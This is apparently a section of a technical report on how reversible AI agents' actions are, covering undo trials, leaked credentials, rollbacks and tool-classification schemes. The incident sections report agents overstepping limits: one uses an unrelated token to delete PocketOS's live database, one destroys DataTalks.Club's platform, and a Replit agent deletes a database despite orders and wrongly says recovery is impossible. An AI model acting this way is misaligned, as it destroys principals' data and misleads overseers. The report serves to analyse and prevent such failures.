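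Unstaging a file was also harder to reverse than it looked. Git can hold one version of a file for the next commit while the user keeps editing another on disk. After the agent unstaged such a file, adding it again staged the newer version from disk. The undo would have been exact if the two versions had matched.

In SQLite, deleting a newly created table normally returned the database to its starting state, except that tables using AUTOINCREMENT left behind an empty internal table. But in one pair of trials, someone added a row to the new table before it was deleted. Deleting the table erased that row, and the database again matched its starting state exactly. A guard that checked for new rows would prevent the deletion.

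The tool for updating rows committed each change before returning a result to the agent, so a rollback could not undo it. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value and ran a conditional update, such as "set the price back to £10 if it is still £12". This restored the row even when somebody had since edited a different row. When somebody had edited the same row, the condition failed and the later value stayed.

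Such a condition can't detect all later work. If a manager has reviewed the mistaken £12 price and decided to keep it, the value is still £12, so the conditional update would overturn that decision. A version number or a record of who last approved the price would prevent this.

The trials with later work gave three different combinations of results:

| Recovery | Database or project matches its starting state | Later work survives |
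|---|---|---|
| Delete the new table after someone adds a row | yes | no |
| Reverse an update after someone edits another row | no | yes |
| Undo "the last commit" after a colleague's commit | no | no |

No recovery could have had "yes" in both columns, because any later work that survives inside the state boundary makes the result differ from the starting state. When there was later work inside the boundary, a perfect match is a sign that the recovery erased it.

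### Recovering drafts in a browser

A recovery can also bring back only part of what was there. Besides reopening closed tabs, the browser trials tested other ways of getting a draft back, on pages that saved the text at different times:

| When the page saved the draft | Open the page afresh | Reopen the closed tab | Restart the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or only in storage tied to the tab | nothing returns | all returns in Chromium and Firefox, nothing in Safari | nothing returns |
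| After the first edit only | first edit returns | all returns in Chromium and Firefox, first edit in Safari | first edit returns |
| After every edit | all returns | all returns | all returns |

These results are for plain text boxes, and the restart column covers only Chromium and Firefox. Each browser had its own profile, the folder where it keeps a user's stored data. When Chromium and Firefox restarted with a different profile, neither recovered any of the draft, however often the page had saved it.

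An agent that loads the page again and finds an empty form might conclude that the draft is lost, even though reopening the closed tab would have restored all of it. The trials tested specific ways of recovering the draft, so an empty form shows only that one of them failed.

On the page that saved only the first edit, a user who has written three paragraphs may get only one back. This loss is harder to notice than an empty box. An agent that never read the original can't tell that two paragraphs are missing, and it might submit the form without them.

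### Three tests of recovery

The trials suggest checking three things separately after any attempt to undo an action:

- whether the mistaken effect is gone
- whether later work has survived
- whether anyone outside has seen the change or acted on it.

Waghmare and Sufi recommend measuring the first two, and the third is one of their conditions for exact restoration. But they ran their trials with invented data on their own computers, where there were no outsiders, so they couldn't measure how often a real recovery fails the third test.

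The principal can see both the mistaken effect and the later work in the system itself, by comparing the tax rate with the old one and checking that the delivery page is still there. Finding out whether anyone has seen a change requires access records, which may be incomplete or belong to another company.

### A password in a public repository

Suppose the shop's agent commits a settings file that contains the password for the customer database. The agent then pushes the commit to a public repository (a project with its history) on GitHub, a website that hosts Git projects. Anyone can now read the password, and they can use it if the database accepts connections from the internet.

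Reverting the commit removes the file from the current version, but the password stays in the history, and anyone who copies the project gets that history too. A hard reset followed by a force-push removes the commit from the branch. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that even then the password may remain in other people's copies, in cached pages on GitHub, and in pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change. The shop has to ask the owners of other copies to clean them up, and GitHub will not provide their contact details.

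People search for commits that others have tried to delete. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched a public archive of GitHub activity for force-pushes since 2020 that had removed commits without adding any. The deleted commits were still available on GitHub, and reporting the secrets in them earned $25,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Truffle Security's *how to scan force pushed commits for secrets* estimates that tens of millions of such commits are publicly visible, though most of them probably contain no secrets.

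Git keeps old commits even when they are no longer on a branch, which made it possible to recover the delivery page after a hard reset but also makes the password hard to remove. The shop wants deleted work to stay available and deleted secrets to disappear, but Git handles both in the same way.

Trying to remove the password from the whole history can also cause damage. GitHub warns that rewriting the history changes the identifiers of the affected commit and every later one, which breaks tools that rely on those identifiers. It also removes the digital signatures that show who made each commit. If colleagues keep working during the clean-up, the shop must either start again or discard their work. A colleague with an old copy can bring the password back with an ordinary pull and push, and anyone with an old copy can compare it with the cleaned version to see exactly what the shop wanted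 to hide.

GitHub advises revoking or replacing the password first, and says this may be enough. GitHub Support helps remove data only when replacing credentials can't deal with the risk. A customer's home address might qualify, since it can't be revoked or replaced the way a password can.

Replacing the password is compensation, because the old one is still public but no longer opens the database. Anyone who copied the customer records before the replacement still has them, so the shop also needs to check the database's access log for the whole period between the push and the replacement.

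The push took the agent a second or two. If, for example, 12 programs use the password and each takes 15 minutes to update, replacing it takes three hours, and any program the shop forgets to update will stop working. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, says teams put off replacing them because they fear such outages.

Its figures suggest that many never get round to it. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a retest of credentials that had leaked in 2022 and worked at the time. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. The company also gives shares for later years:

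| Year of leak | Still valid at the latest check |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

If leaks from different years are comparable, about a quarter of credentials stop working within about a year, and only a few more do in each year after that. A team that doesn't replace a leaked password quickly will probably leave it in use for years. GitGuardian sells tools for managing leaked credentials, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. Its figures measure how many leaked credentials still work, not how many have been misused.

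Credentials on ordinary websites also stay exposed for a long time. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced working credentials through nine snapshots of the web and found that they stayed public for 12 months on average. Only 10% were gone after the first month.

Some developers respond to a leak in ways that don't help. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* covers 22,000 working credentials found on GitLab and Bitbucket, two other hosting sites, in autumn 2025. Most developers who had tried to fix the leak had overwritten the file, deleted the repository or rewritten the history, none of which stops the credential from working. The sample excludes credentials that developers had properly replaced, because those no longer worked, so it doesn't show that most developers make this mistake. But an agent cleaning up its own leak could easily make the same mistake and report that it has removed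 the credential.

### Reporting a partial recovery

"Recovered" and "not recovered" are too crude for most of these cases. A short list with four entries is more informative: what returned, what residue remains, what the recovery cost, and how long it took. For two of the examples, it might look like this:

| | Merge commit undone by a soft reset | Leaked password replaced after two days |
|---|---|---|
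| What returned | the branch, the staged changes and the files | sole access to the database |
| Residue | no record that a merge was under way | the old password is public; a stranger may have copied customer records |
| Cost | one command, plus setting up the merge again | three hours of work, plus any outage |
| Time | a few minutes | two days of exposure, including the repair |

The entry for residue should include any disclosure and any later work that the recovery erased. The entry for time should cover the whole period in which the state was wrong, because three hours of repair is much worse after two days of exposure than straight away. "Unknown" is also a useful entry. If the shop's database keeps no access log, the report should state that nobody knows whether a stranger connected.

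The list is more useful than a percentage such as "95% restored", which depends on what someone decides to count. Waghmare and Sufi checked four parts of the Git project, and the soft reset after the merge commit restored three of them, or 75%. Measured in bytes, the figure would be close to 100%, because the missing markers are tiny. A developer couldn't tell from either number that the next commit won't be recorded as a merge.

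A percentage can also reward the wrong method. Leaving out the cases with no saved copy, the file trials give these totals:

| Method | File matches its starting state | Agent's edit gone | Later edit survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole copy | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 8 |
| Guarded copy | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Three-way merge | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 8 |

If "percentage restored" means how often the file matches its starting state, the whole copy scores 100% and the merge 33%, even though the whole copy erased somebody's work in every case where there was work to lose. Percentages are still useful for showing how often a method passes one clearly defined test, as long as the report also gives the number of cases.

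The list doesn't always show which of two recoveries is better. Suppose one method would return all of the shop's orders but take a day, and another would return all but ten within an hour. The shop's owner might choose the faster one if those ten customers are easy to phone. Combining everything into one score would settle the choice in advance, using weights the owner may not agree with.

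## Deployments and deleted infrastructure

Deploying software puts a new version into use on the servers that run it. A rollback restores the previous version, often within minutes, because version control keeps the old code. But reinstalling the old code doesn't change any data the new version saved while it was running.

### Old code and new data

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives an example in its guidance on rollback safety. A new version of a program compresses data before saving it to disk. A rollback restores the old code exactly, but customers get errors because the old version can't read the compressed files.

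Errors can also appear without a rollback, because large services update a few servers at a time and so run the old and new versions at once. In another AWS example, servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are working, and a new version changes a single number in the code to lengthen the interval to ten. Servers still running the old version receive no signal from the updated servers for more than five seconds, treat them as down and close the connection.

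Renaming a database column causes both problems. Suppose an online shop keeps telephone numbers in a column called "phone". An agent renames the column "mobile" and deploys code that uses the new name. During the deployment, every server still running the old code fails when it queries a column that no longer exists. If the new code has a bug, rolling it back makes all the servers fail the same way.

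The renaming by itself is exactly reversible, because changing the name back keeps all the phone numbers, including those added since. But the name and the code have to change at the same moment on every server, so the shop would probably have to go offline for the switch. If the new version had also begun saving numbers in another format, such as with a country code, the old code might not be able to handle them after the name was changed back.

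A staged change avoids this by keeping both columns for a while. Version 1 is the original code (the example applies AWS's general method to a column):

| Step | Code reads | Code writes | Safe to roll back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty "mobile" column | phone | phone | – |
| 2. Deploy version 2 | phone | both | version 1 |
| 3. Copy the older numbers into "mobile" | phone | both | version 1 |
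| 4. Deploy version 3 | mobile | both | version 2 |
| 5. Deploy version 4 | mobile | mobile | version 3 |
| 6. Delete "phone" | mobile | mobile | none |

Until the last step, the shop can always go back one version without losing a phone number, and the two versions can run side by side. Going back two versions may not work. Once version 4 is in use, new customers have nothing under "phone", so version 2 would show no number for them.

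The order of the steps matters too. If the copying in step 3 starts while one server still runs version 1, that server can save a changed number under "phone" after that customer's number has been copied. The old number then stays in "mobile" and reappears in step 4. The same happens if the shop rolls back to version 1 for a day and then continues without repeating step 3. Sandeep Pokkunuri, who wrote the AWS guidance, describes checking every server at the end of each phase of a large change to Amazon's DynamoDB database service.

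When an AWS service switches from one file format to another, the first phase, which AWS calls Prepare, lets every server read the new format while they all keep writing the old one. In the second phase, Activate, the servers start writing the new format. AWS usually waits a few days between the two, because after Activate the team can no longer return to the version before Prepare. The servers must also be able to read the old format until someone has converted every old file.

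This way, the shop needs three deployments instead of one, and because they are three days apart, the renaming takes about a week. In return, recovering from a bug found on any of those days takes a few minutes. An agent told only to rename a column can do it with one command, so the team's deployment rules need to require the longer route.

AWS also tests rollbacks in a test environment. It installs a new version on about half of the servers, then on all of them, and then rolls it back in the same gradual way. Earlier tests had missed problems because each service had only one server or the team updated all the servers at once, so the old and new versions never ran together.

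### When a rollback makes things worse

Willison (2022) quotes a warning from a paper on DynamoDB that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the deployment. This happened to Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, at great expense on 1 August 2012. The SEC, the US markets regulator, set out the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Five days earlier, Knight had begun installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth. In 2005, Knight had moved the code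 that counted completed shares without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests.

While trying to stop this, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg, as the eighth already was. The old code had been harmless before the deployment only because no orders arrived with the flag set. After the rollback, orders were still arriving with the flag set.

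In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Stopping the software prevented further trades but did not reverse the completed ones. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. Its orders had also moved the prices at which other investors traded, which benefited some of them but not others.

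Knight could have fixed the mistake at almost no cost by correcting the eighth server before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have been safer than experimenting with the code while it traded. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

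### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it kept its live database with Railway, a cloud provider. Its founder wrote in a post on X that an AI agent had destroyed the company's production data (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

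An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system. When it found a credential that didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion request to Railway's API. The request deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

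Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it could delete storage. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had the widest access available and that Railway offered narrower tokens, but its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such text reads like a confession but doesn't show that the system understood what it had done.

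The call that deleted the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists among the feature's limitations that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. A single call was therefore enough to lose the data, whereas in the earlier thought experiment about a deleted backup, the data was lost only if a second mistake followed.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so the rental firms could work again, but without any bookings or accounts created since the backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers existed only in the payment system, which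 kept billing them, and Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out.

Railway later restored the data. It also keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes from when they got in touch. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS recovered all its data. The rental firms had been working from the old backup in the meantime, so PocketOS would also have had to combine their newer bookings with the recovered ones.

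Accounts differ on the dates of the deletion and the recovery. Leib calls Sunday 26 April the day after the deletion, but Crane, posting on Saturday 25 April, wrote that it happened on Friday afternoon and called 23 April the day before it. That puts the deletion on 24 April, the date also given in the AI Incident Database. Leib writes that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows the announcement dated 27 April. A difference in time zones would explain this if Crane posted late on Sunday in the United States. The full data was therefore missing for about two days.

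### Nine seconds against thirty hours

Thirty hours is 108,000 seconds, so it took 12,000 times as long to reach the point at which Crane wrote the post as it had taken to delete the data. But 30 hours was neither the length of the complete outage, since the firms were working again with old data, nor the time until the data returned. Other reasonable choices give very different ratios:

| Time counted as recovery | Length | Ratio to nine seconds |
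|---|---|---|
| Railway's restoration, once Cooper and Crane were in touch | 30 minutes | 200 |
| From the deletion to Crane's post | 30 hours | 12,000 |
| From the deletion to the return of the data | about 48 hours | about 19,000 |

It took most of the two days to reach someone who had both a usable backup and the authority to restore it. Even the 30-minute figure depends on the starting point chosen, because Crane's first post already quotes a reply from Cooper on X.

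The ratio also measures elapsed time rather than hours of work, so it leaves out the labor of staff at every rental firm who spent Saturday looking for bookings, and the weeks of correcting bills. It does not measure the risk of permanent loss, although for two days nobody at PocketOS knew whether the data still existed. Like the money ratios discussed earlier, it is large mainly because the action took so little.

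### Three more deletions

Two months before the PocketOS case, an agent deleted DataTalks.Club's online course platform. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, gives a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what it has created. On 26 February he was working on a new computer, but the state file was still on his old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and started creating everything again.

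Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent, Claude Code, to delete the duplicates. He then copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the new state file with the old one and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, on the grounds that Terraform should remove what it had created. This was a reasonable way to undo the creation of the duplicates, but the command deletes whatever the state file lists, and the file now listed the real platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. The command deleted all of this, along with the automatic backups.

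As at Knight, the worst damage came from an attempt to undo a smaller mistake, in this case duplicate servers that cost a little money and hurt nobody. An inverse action is safe only if it affects the same things as the original, and nobody checked the list to confirm that it did.

Grigorev couldn't see any backups in his AWS account. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night a program restores the latest one to a spare database and checks that it can be read. He also runs every destructive command himself.

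In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose software builds applications from written requests, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, even though he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin reported that the agent said a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. An agent's statement that something can't be undone is therefore weak evidence. Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed the agent, especially if the backup had been due to expire.

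The software company Atlassian deleted 883 of its customers' sites on 5 April 2022. No AI agent was involved, but the company's public review, Atlassian (2022), describes the recovery in unusual detail. One team asked another to delete an old app from customers' sites and mistakenly supplied the identifiers of the sites themselves. The API accepted either kind of identifier and gave no warning. Colleagues had reviewed the script, and it had already run correctly on 30 sites with the right identifiers. The second run took 23 minutes, and restoring all the sites took up to 14 days.

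Recovering the sites took about 880 times as long as deleting them. But the script deleted the sites one after another, at an average of 1.6 seconds each, so for a customer who waited the full 14 days, recovery took closer to 770,000 times as long as deletion.

Atlassian had good backups, and for most customers it lost no more than the last five minutes of data before the deletion. It initially restored some databases for 57 customers to an earlier point, then recovered the missing data. Recovery was slow partly because each data store also held the data of customers whose sites were still running, so restoring a whole store would have erased their later work. Engineers had to extract the deleted customers' data piece by piece, and they had a method for restoring one site but not hundreds.

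Their first approach created a new site for each deleted one. The new sites had new identifiers, but other systems still had the old ones on record, so each restoration needed about 70 steps and a batch took about 48 hours. At that rate, the work would have taken three weeks. The second approach reused the old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours a site. It brought back 771 of the 883 sites in four days, although the first approach had already restored service for just over half of the affected users. Identifiers are easy to leave outside the state boundary, but in this case the time and work needed for recovery depended on whether they were restored.

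The deletion also made recovery harder. Atlassian didn't know whom to write to because the script had deleted the site administrators' contact details, and most of the affected customers couldn't report the problem in the usual way because the support form required a valid site address.

### Who asks, by which route and until when

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both got their data back from copies that they couldn't see and only the provider could restore. The deletions looked permanent to the customers, but the right employee could reverse them, in 30 minutes in one case and a day in the other. In other accidents at Railway in 2026, whether the data could be recovered depended heavily on the details.

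On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API call and asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. If Railway already had a disaster backup of that volume, as Abdelwahab's description suggests, the data may still have existed at the time. Crane's post had millions of views within days, and it is hard to know whether a customer who drew less attention would have had the same result.

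After the PocketOS recovery, a customer who had accidentally wiped a live database with a DROP SCHEMA CASCADE command asked for the same remedy (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Someone on the forum replied that Railway's safeguard covered deleted volumes, and that this volume was intact. Emptying the database was therefore harder to recover from than deleting the storage underneath it. The customer turned to the database's own log to rebuild the data.

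*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a user who accidentally deleted a Railway volume in July and had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. The user tried to reconnect the volume to a service. The command reported success, but the volume stayed frozen and the user lost the data, which was only for development. Recovering the volume required a link that Railway had emailed to the administrators.

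| What someone deleted | Route | Way back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volume, 13 April | API | none, according to an employee | no recovery reported |
| A volume, 24 April (PocketOS) | API | Railway's off-site backup | all data back in about two days |
| A database's contents | database command | the customer's own copies and logs | recovery still under way when the thread closed |
| A volume, July | one with a 48-hour delay | a link emailed to administrators | data lost, because the user tried another way |

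Whether someone can restore a deleted volume therefore depends on the route as well as the principal and the recovery window. The window is often the hardest of these to find out, because customers don't usually know how long a provider keeps copies it hasn't promised them. It is safer to assume before an action that no such copies exist, but after an accident it is sensible to ask the provider at once, and to ask again if the first answer is no. In the language of reverse plans, a backup that may or may not exist makes a deletion weakly reversible at best.

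### Delaying the deletion

When the agent deleted PocketOS's volume, the same deletion through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, would have been easy to cancel. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how this works:

1. Railway marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead.
2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits for an instruction to cancel, or for the time to run out.
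4. If somebody cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data on the disk.

The delay was optional in the code, and the API deleted volumes immediately, so its documentation, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, described the deletion as permanent. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms that Railway then gave the API call the same two-day delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May. Railway now also delays the deletion of the backups.

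The step that nobody can undo comes last, as with Gray's cash machine. Crane knew of the deletion within ten minutes and could have cancelled it from an email if the API had worked this way in April. PocketOS would then have been offline for perhaps a quarter of an hour.

During the 48-hour delay, the volume is frozen and its service stops working. The undo is therefore inexact, because it doesn't give back the lost time. But the outage also makes the delay useful, since if the database kept working, nobody would notice the mistake until the data was gone. Atlassian chose the same design after its own accident, announcing in November 2022 that it would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it and that administrators could ask for it back during that time.

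How long should the delay be? Two days is enough for a busy database, whose users complain within minutes. It is short for an archive that somebody opens once a quarter, and even for an ordinary database if an agent deletes it on a Friday evening and the administrators don't read their email until Monday. Another day of delay is worthwhile if

chance that the deletion is a mistake × loss if it becomes permanent × share of mistakes that someone first notices on that day > cost of keeping the data for that day.

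Suppose that one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, that a permanent loss costs $50,000, and that people first notice 2% of mistakes on the third day. Keeping deleted data for that third day is then worth an average of $1 per deletion. One Railway customer put the price of keeping 116 megabytes at about two cents a month. At that rate, keeping 100 gigabytes costs roughly 57 cents a day, so the third day would be worth more than it costs. All of these figures except the storage price are invented.

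### What the delay costs

Besides adding storage charges, a grace period for deleted volumes can block new deployments. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on Railway's free plan had deleted a service to reinstall it. The old volume still counted towards the user's storage limit, so the new installation failed, and the user could not speed up the deletion. Railway could help this user by adding a command that deletes a waiting volume immediately, but an agent in the same position would have a reason to use the command, which would remove the protection the grace period provides.

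A delay can also mislead whoever asked for the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon repeated a deletion five times because Railway reported success each time but the volume was still there. The first attempt had already queued the volume for deletion after 48 hours. meirelon filed a bug report, but an agent might have looked for a more forceful method, such as wiping the contents with a database command, which the delay doesn't cover. meirelon suggested that the message say the volume is queued for deletion and will be kept for 48 hours. An agent reading that message would also know that it could still correct a mistake.

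Sometimes people need data to be gone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right in many circumstances to have their personal data erased without undue delay. A wait of two days, or even 14, probably causes little difficulty for most such requests. Backups are a bigger problem because, as with the leaked password in Git, the copies that make recovery possible also make erasure harder. Railway keeps monthly backups for 89 days, so a company that erases a customer's record from its live database may still hold it in a backup.

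A provider can't simply abolish permanent deletion, because laws and contracts sometimes require it. Atlassian's script therefore had two modes, according to a statement by its chief technology officer quoted in TechRadar (2022). One marked data for deletion but left it recoverable, and the other deleted it permanently. The engineers ran the script with the wrong identifiers and in the wrong mode, so a single setting bypassed recoverable deletion. A company that needs both modes can put permanent deletion in a separate tool that requires a credential its agents don't have and a person to check the list of what will be deleted.

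## Classifying an agent's tool calls by reversibility

A company can prevent its agents from permanently deleting things only if someone has identified the tools that do so. An agent may use hundreds of tools from different suppliers, so the program that runs it needs labels it can check before each call. Many tools already have simple labels, and three research groups proposed more detailed ones in 2026. The labels differ for some ordinary calls.

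### The hints that tools already carry

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A supplier runs a server that lists its tools, and a client on the agent's side reads the list and makes the calls. Since March 2025, suppliers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The project's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes what they mean:

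| Hint | Question | Assumed answer if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | no |
| Destructive | If it makes changes, can it do more than add things? | yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | no |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | yes |

A client should therefore assume that a tool without hints might destroy data and contact outsiders. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

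A supplier can also mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the hints were proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. A company can use hints from servers it runs to decide when to ask for approval. For other people's servers, it needs permissions and isolation that work even if the hints are false.

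Even accurate hints give little information about recovery. The Model Context Protocol's C# documentation contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, not with reversible ones. A tool that posts to a company's public account only adds something, so its supplier can truthfully mark it non-destructive, even though nobody can make readers forget the post.

### Three schemes based on recovery

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, each with a suggested policy:

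| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing inside the stated boundary | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal has a full record of the earlier state and can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then report it |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
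| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, or has another effect that nobody can take back or compensate for | Never act alone |

If a call has several effects, the worst one decides its class. An unrecognised call gets R4.

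Zhai and colleagues use a simpler set of four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They call an action idempotent if it leaves the world unchanged, and reversible if it can be undone exactly. Irreversible actions include those that would be too burdensome to compensate for. The classes determine how far an agent rolls back when a user changes the instructions, so they don't come with rules for approval.

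Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the field, the curator, writes down how to reverse each tool's effects:

| Way back | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| The same tool can reverse it while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
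| None, because the action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| None, because the action has an outside effect, such as a sent message | 0 |

Here w is the curator's confidence in the entry, and the loss is a fraction, such as a cancellation fee divided by the price. Before each call that would change something, POLAR uses these entries and the current contents of the database to look for a complete recovery. It blocks the call unless it finds one that scores at least 0.80. POLAR doesn't test whether the recovery would work.

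### The same five calls under each scheme

| Call | R0–R4 | Four classes | POLAR score | Protocol hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | R0 | idempotent | none needed | read-only |
| Edit a file | R1 with a saved copy, otherwise R4 | reversible | up to 1 with a saved copy, otherwise blocked | destructive |
| Create a database table | R2 | reversible | up to 1 | not destructive |
| Refund a payment | R3 | irreversible | 0 | open-world; "destructive" is unclear |
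| Post publicly | R4 | irreversible | 0 | open-world, not destructive |

Some of these entries come from applying the definitions to new cases. Kang and colleagues, for example, wrote recovery rules only for airline, retail and telecoms customer service.

The schemes classify reading a file the same way but differ on edits. The R0–R4 class of an edit depends on whether the agent saves a copy first, while Zhai and colleagues class drafting and revising a document as reversible whether or not a copy exists. Creating a table is R2 because deleting it can leave an empty internal table behind, as the recovery trials confirmed. A user who doesn't care about the leftover table would call the same action reversible.

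The refund is the hardest call to classify because its label depends on why the agent makes it. If an agent refunds £80 to the wrong customer, it can ask for the money back, but the customer has to agree, so the refund is R3. Zhai and colleagues treat payments as irreversible. But if the shop had charged someone £80 by mistake, the same refund would be the compensation for that charge.

The protocol's hints are weakest on the public post. A client that asks for approval only when a tool is marked destructive would let the agent publish without approval. To catch the post, the client would also have to ask about open-world tools, and that would include sending a colleague a calendar invitation.

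### Cases that the definitions get wrong

Zhai and colleagues formally define an action as idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Reading a file meets this condition, and so does setting a price to £12. If the price was £10, the first call changes it and the second does nothing. Deleting a file also qualifies, because the file is already gone the second time. To count as changing nothing, an action must meet a stricter condition, that doing it once has the same result as not doing it.

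The definition's wording excludes changes to the world, and the researchers labelled their tools by hand, so the formula didn't affect their experiment. But the protocol also uses "idempotent" for a call that is safe to repeat. A developer who copied the protocol's hint into this scheme could put the deletion of a customer database in the safest class, where the cost of undoing is zero.

Because the scheme assumes that exact undo takes little effort, its rollback can involve unnecessary work. The agent goes back to the first conflicting action it can't exactly undo, and undoes everything after it, including actions that cause no conflict. Suppose an agent sends out a proposal for an indoor dinner, then moves a large video archive to tape to free disk space. If the user then changes the dinner to an outdoor barbecue, the agent has to spend two days reading the archive back from tape, even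 though the archive has nothing to do with the barbecue.

POLAR gives a recovery with several steps the score of its weakest step. This prevents many good steps from hiding an impossible one, but it also means the score doesn't add up small losses. If cancelling a £200 booking loses 15% of the price and w is 1, the score is 0.85 and the agent may proceed. It may also make 20 such bookings, which would cost £600 to cancel. But POLAR would block a single £200 booking with a 25% cancellation fee, although cancelling it would cost only £50.

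POLAR calculates a total loss, but only to choose among recoveries that have already passed the threshold. Comparing that total with a £100 limit, as a recovery budget would, would stop the agent after three of the 15% bookings. The R0–R4 classes also don't account for losses that add up across calls, since 4,000 compensable calls are all still R2. A pre-approved budget would fix this if it covered the whole task instead of each call.

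A POLAR score of 0.81 can also mean either that the curator is 81% confident that an exact undo exists, or that a reliable compensation loses 19% of the price. The principal may lose everything in the first case, while the loss is known and limited in the second.

The R0–R4 scheme produces odd results for actions that send notifications. A message the agent deliberately sends to outsiders is R4, but the class of a change that sends a notification as a side effect depends only on whether the change is recoverable. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar might therefore be R1 even if the calendar automatically emails 50 clients, while emailing them directly about the new time would be R4. Waghmare and Sufi say the boundary between deliberate messages and side effects needs clearer guidance.

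### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi tested their classes on a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers. They drafted the registry with the help of AI and put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4.

They found the protocol's hints for 481 of these tools and converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other open-world tools became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints gives R2, because no hint covers compensation.

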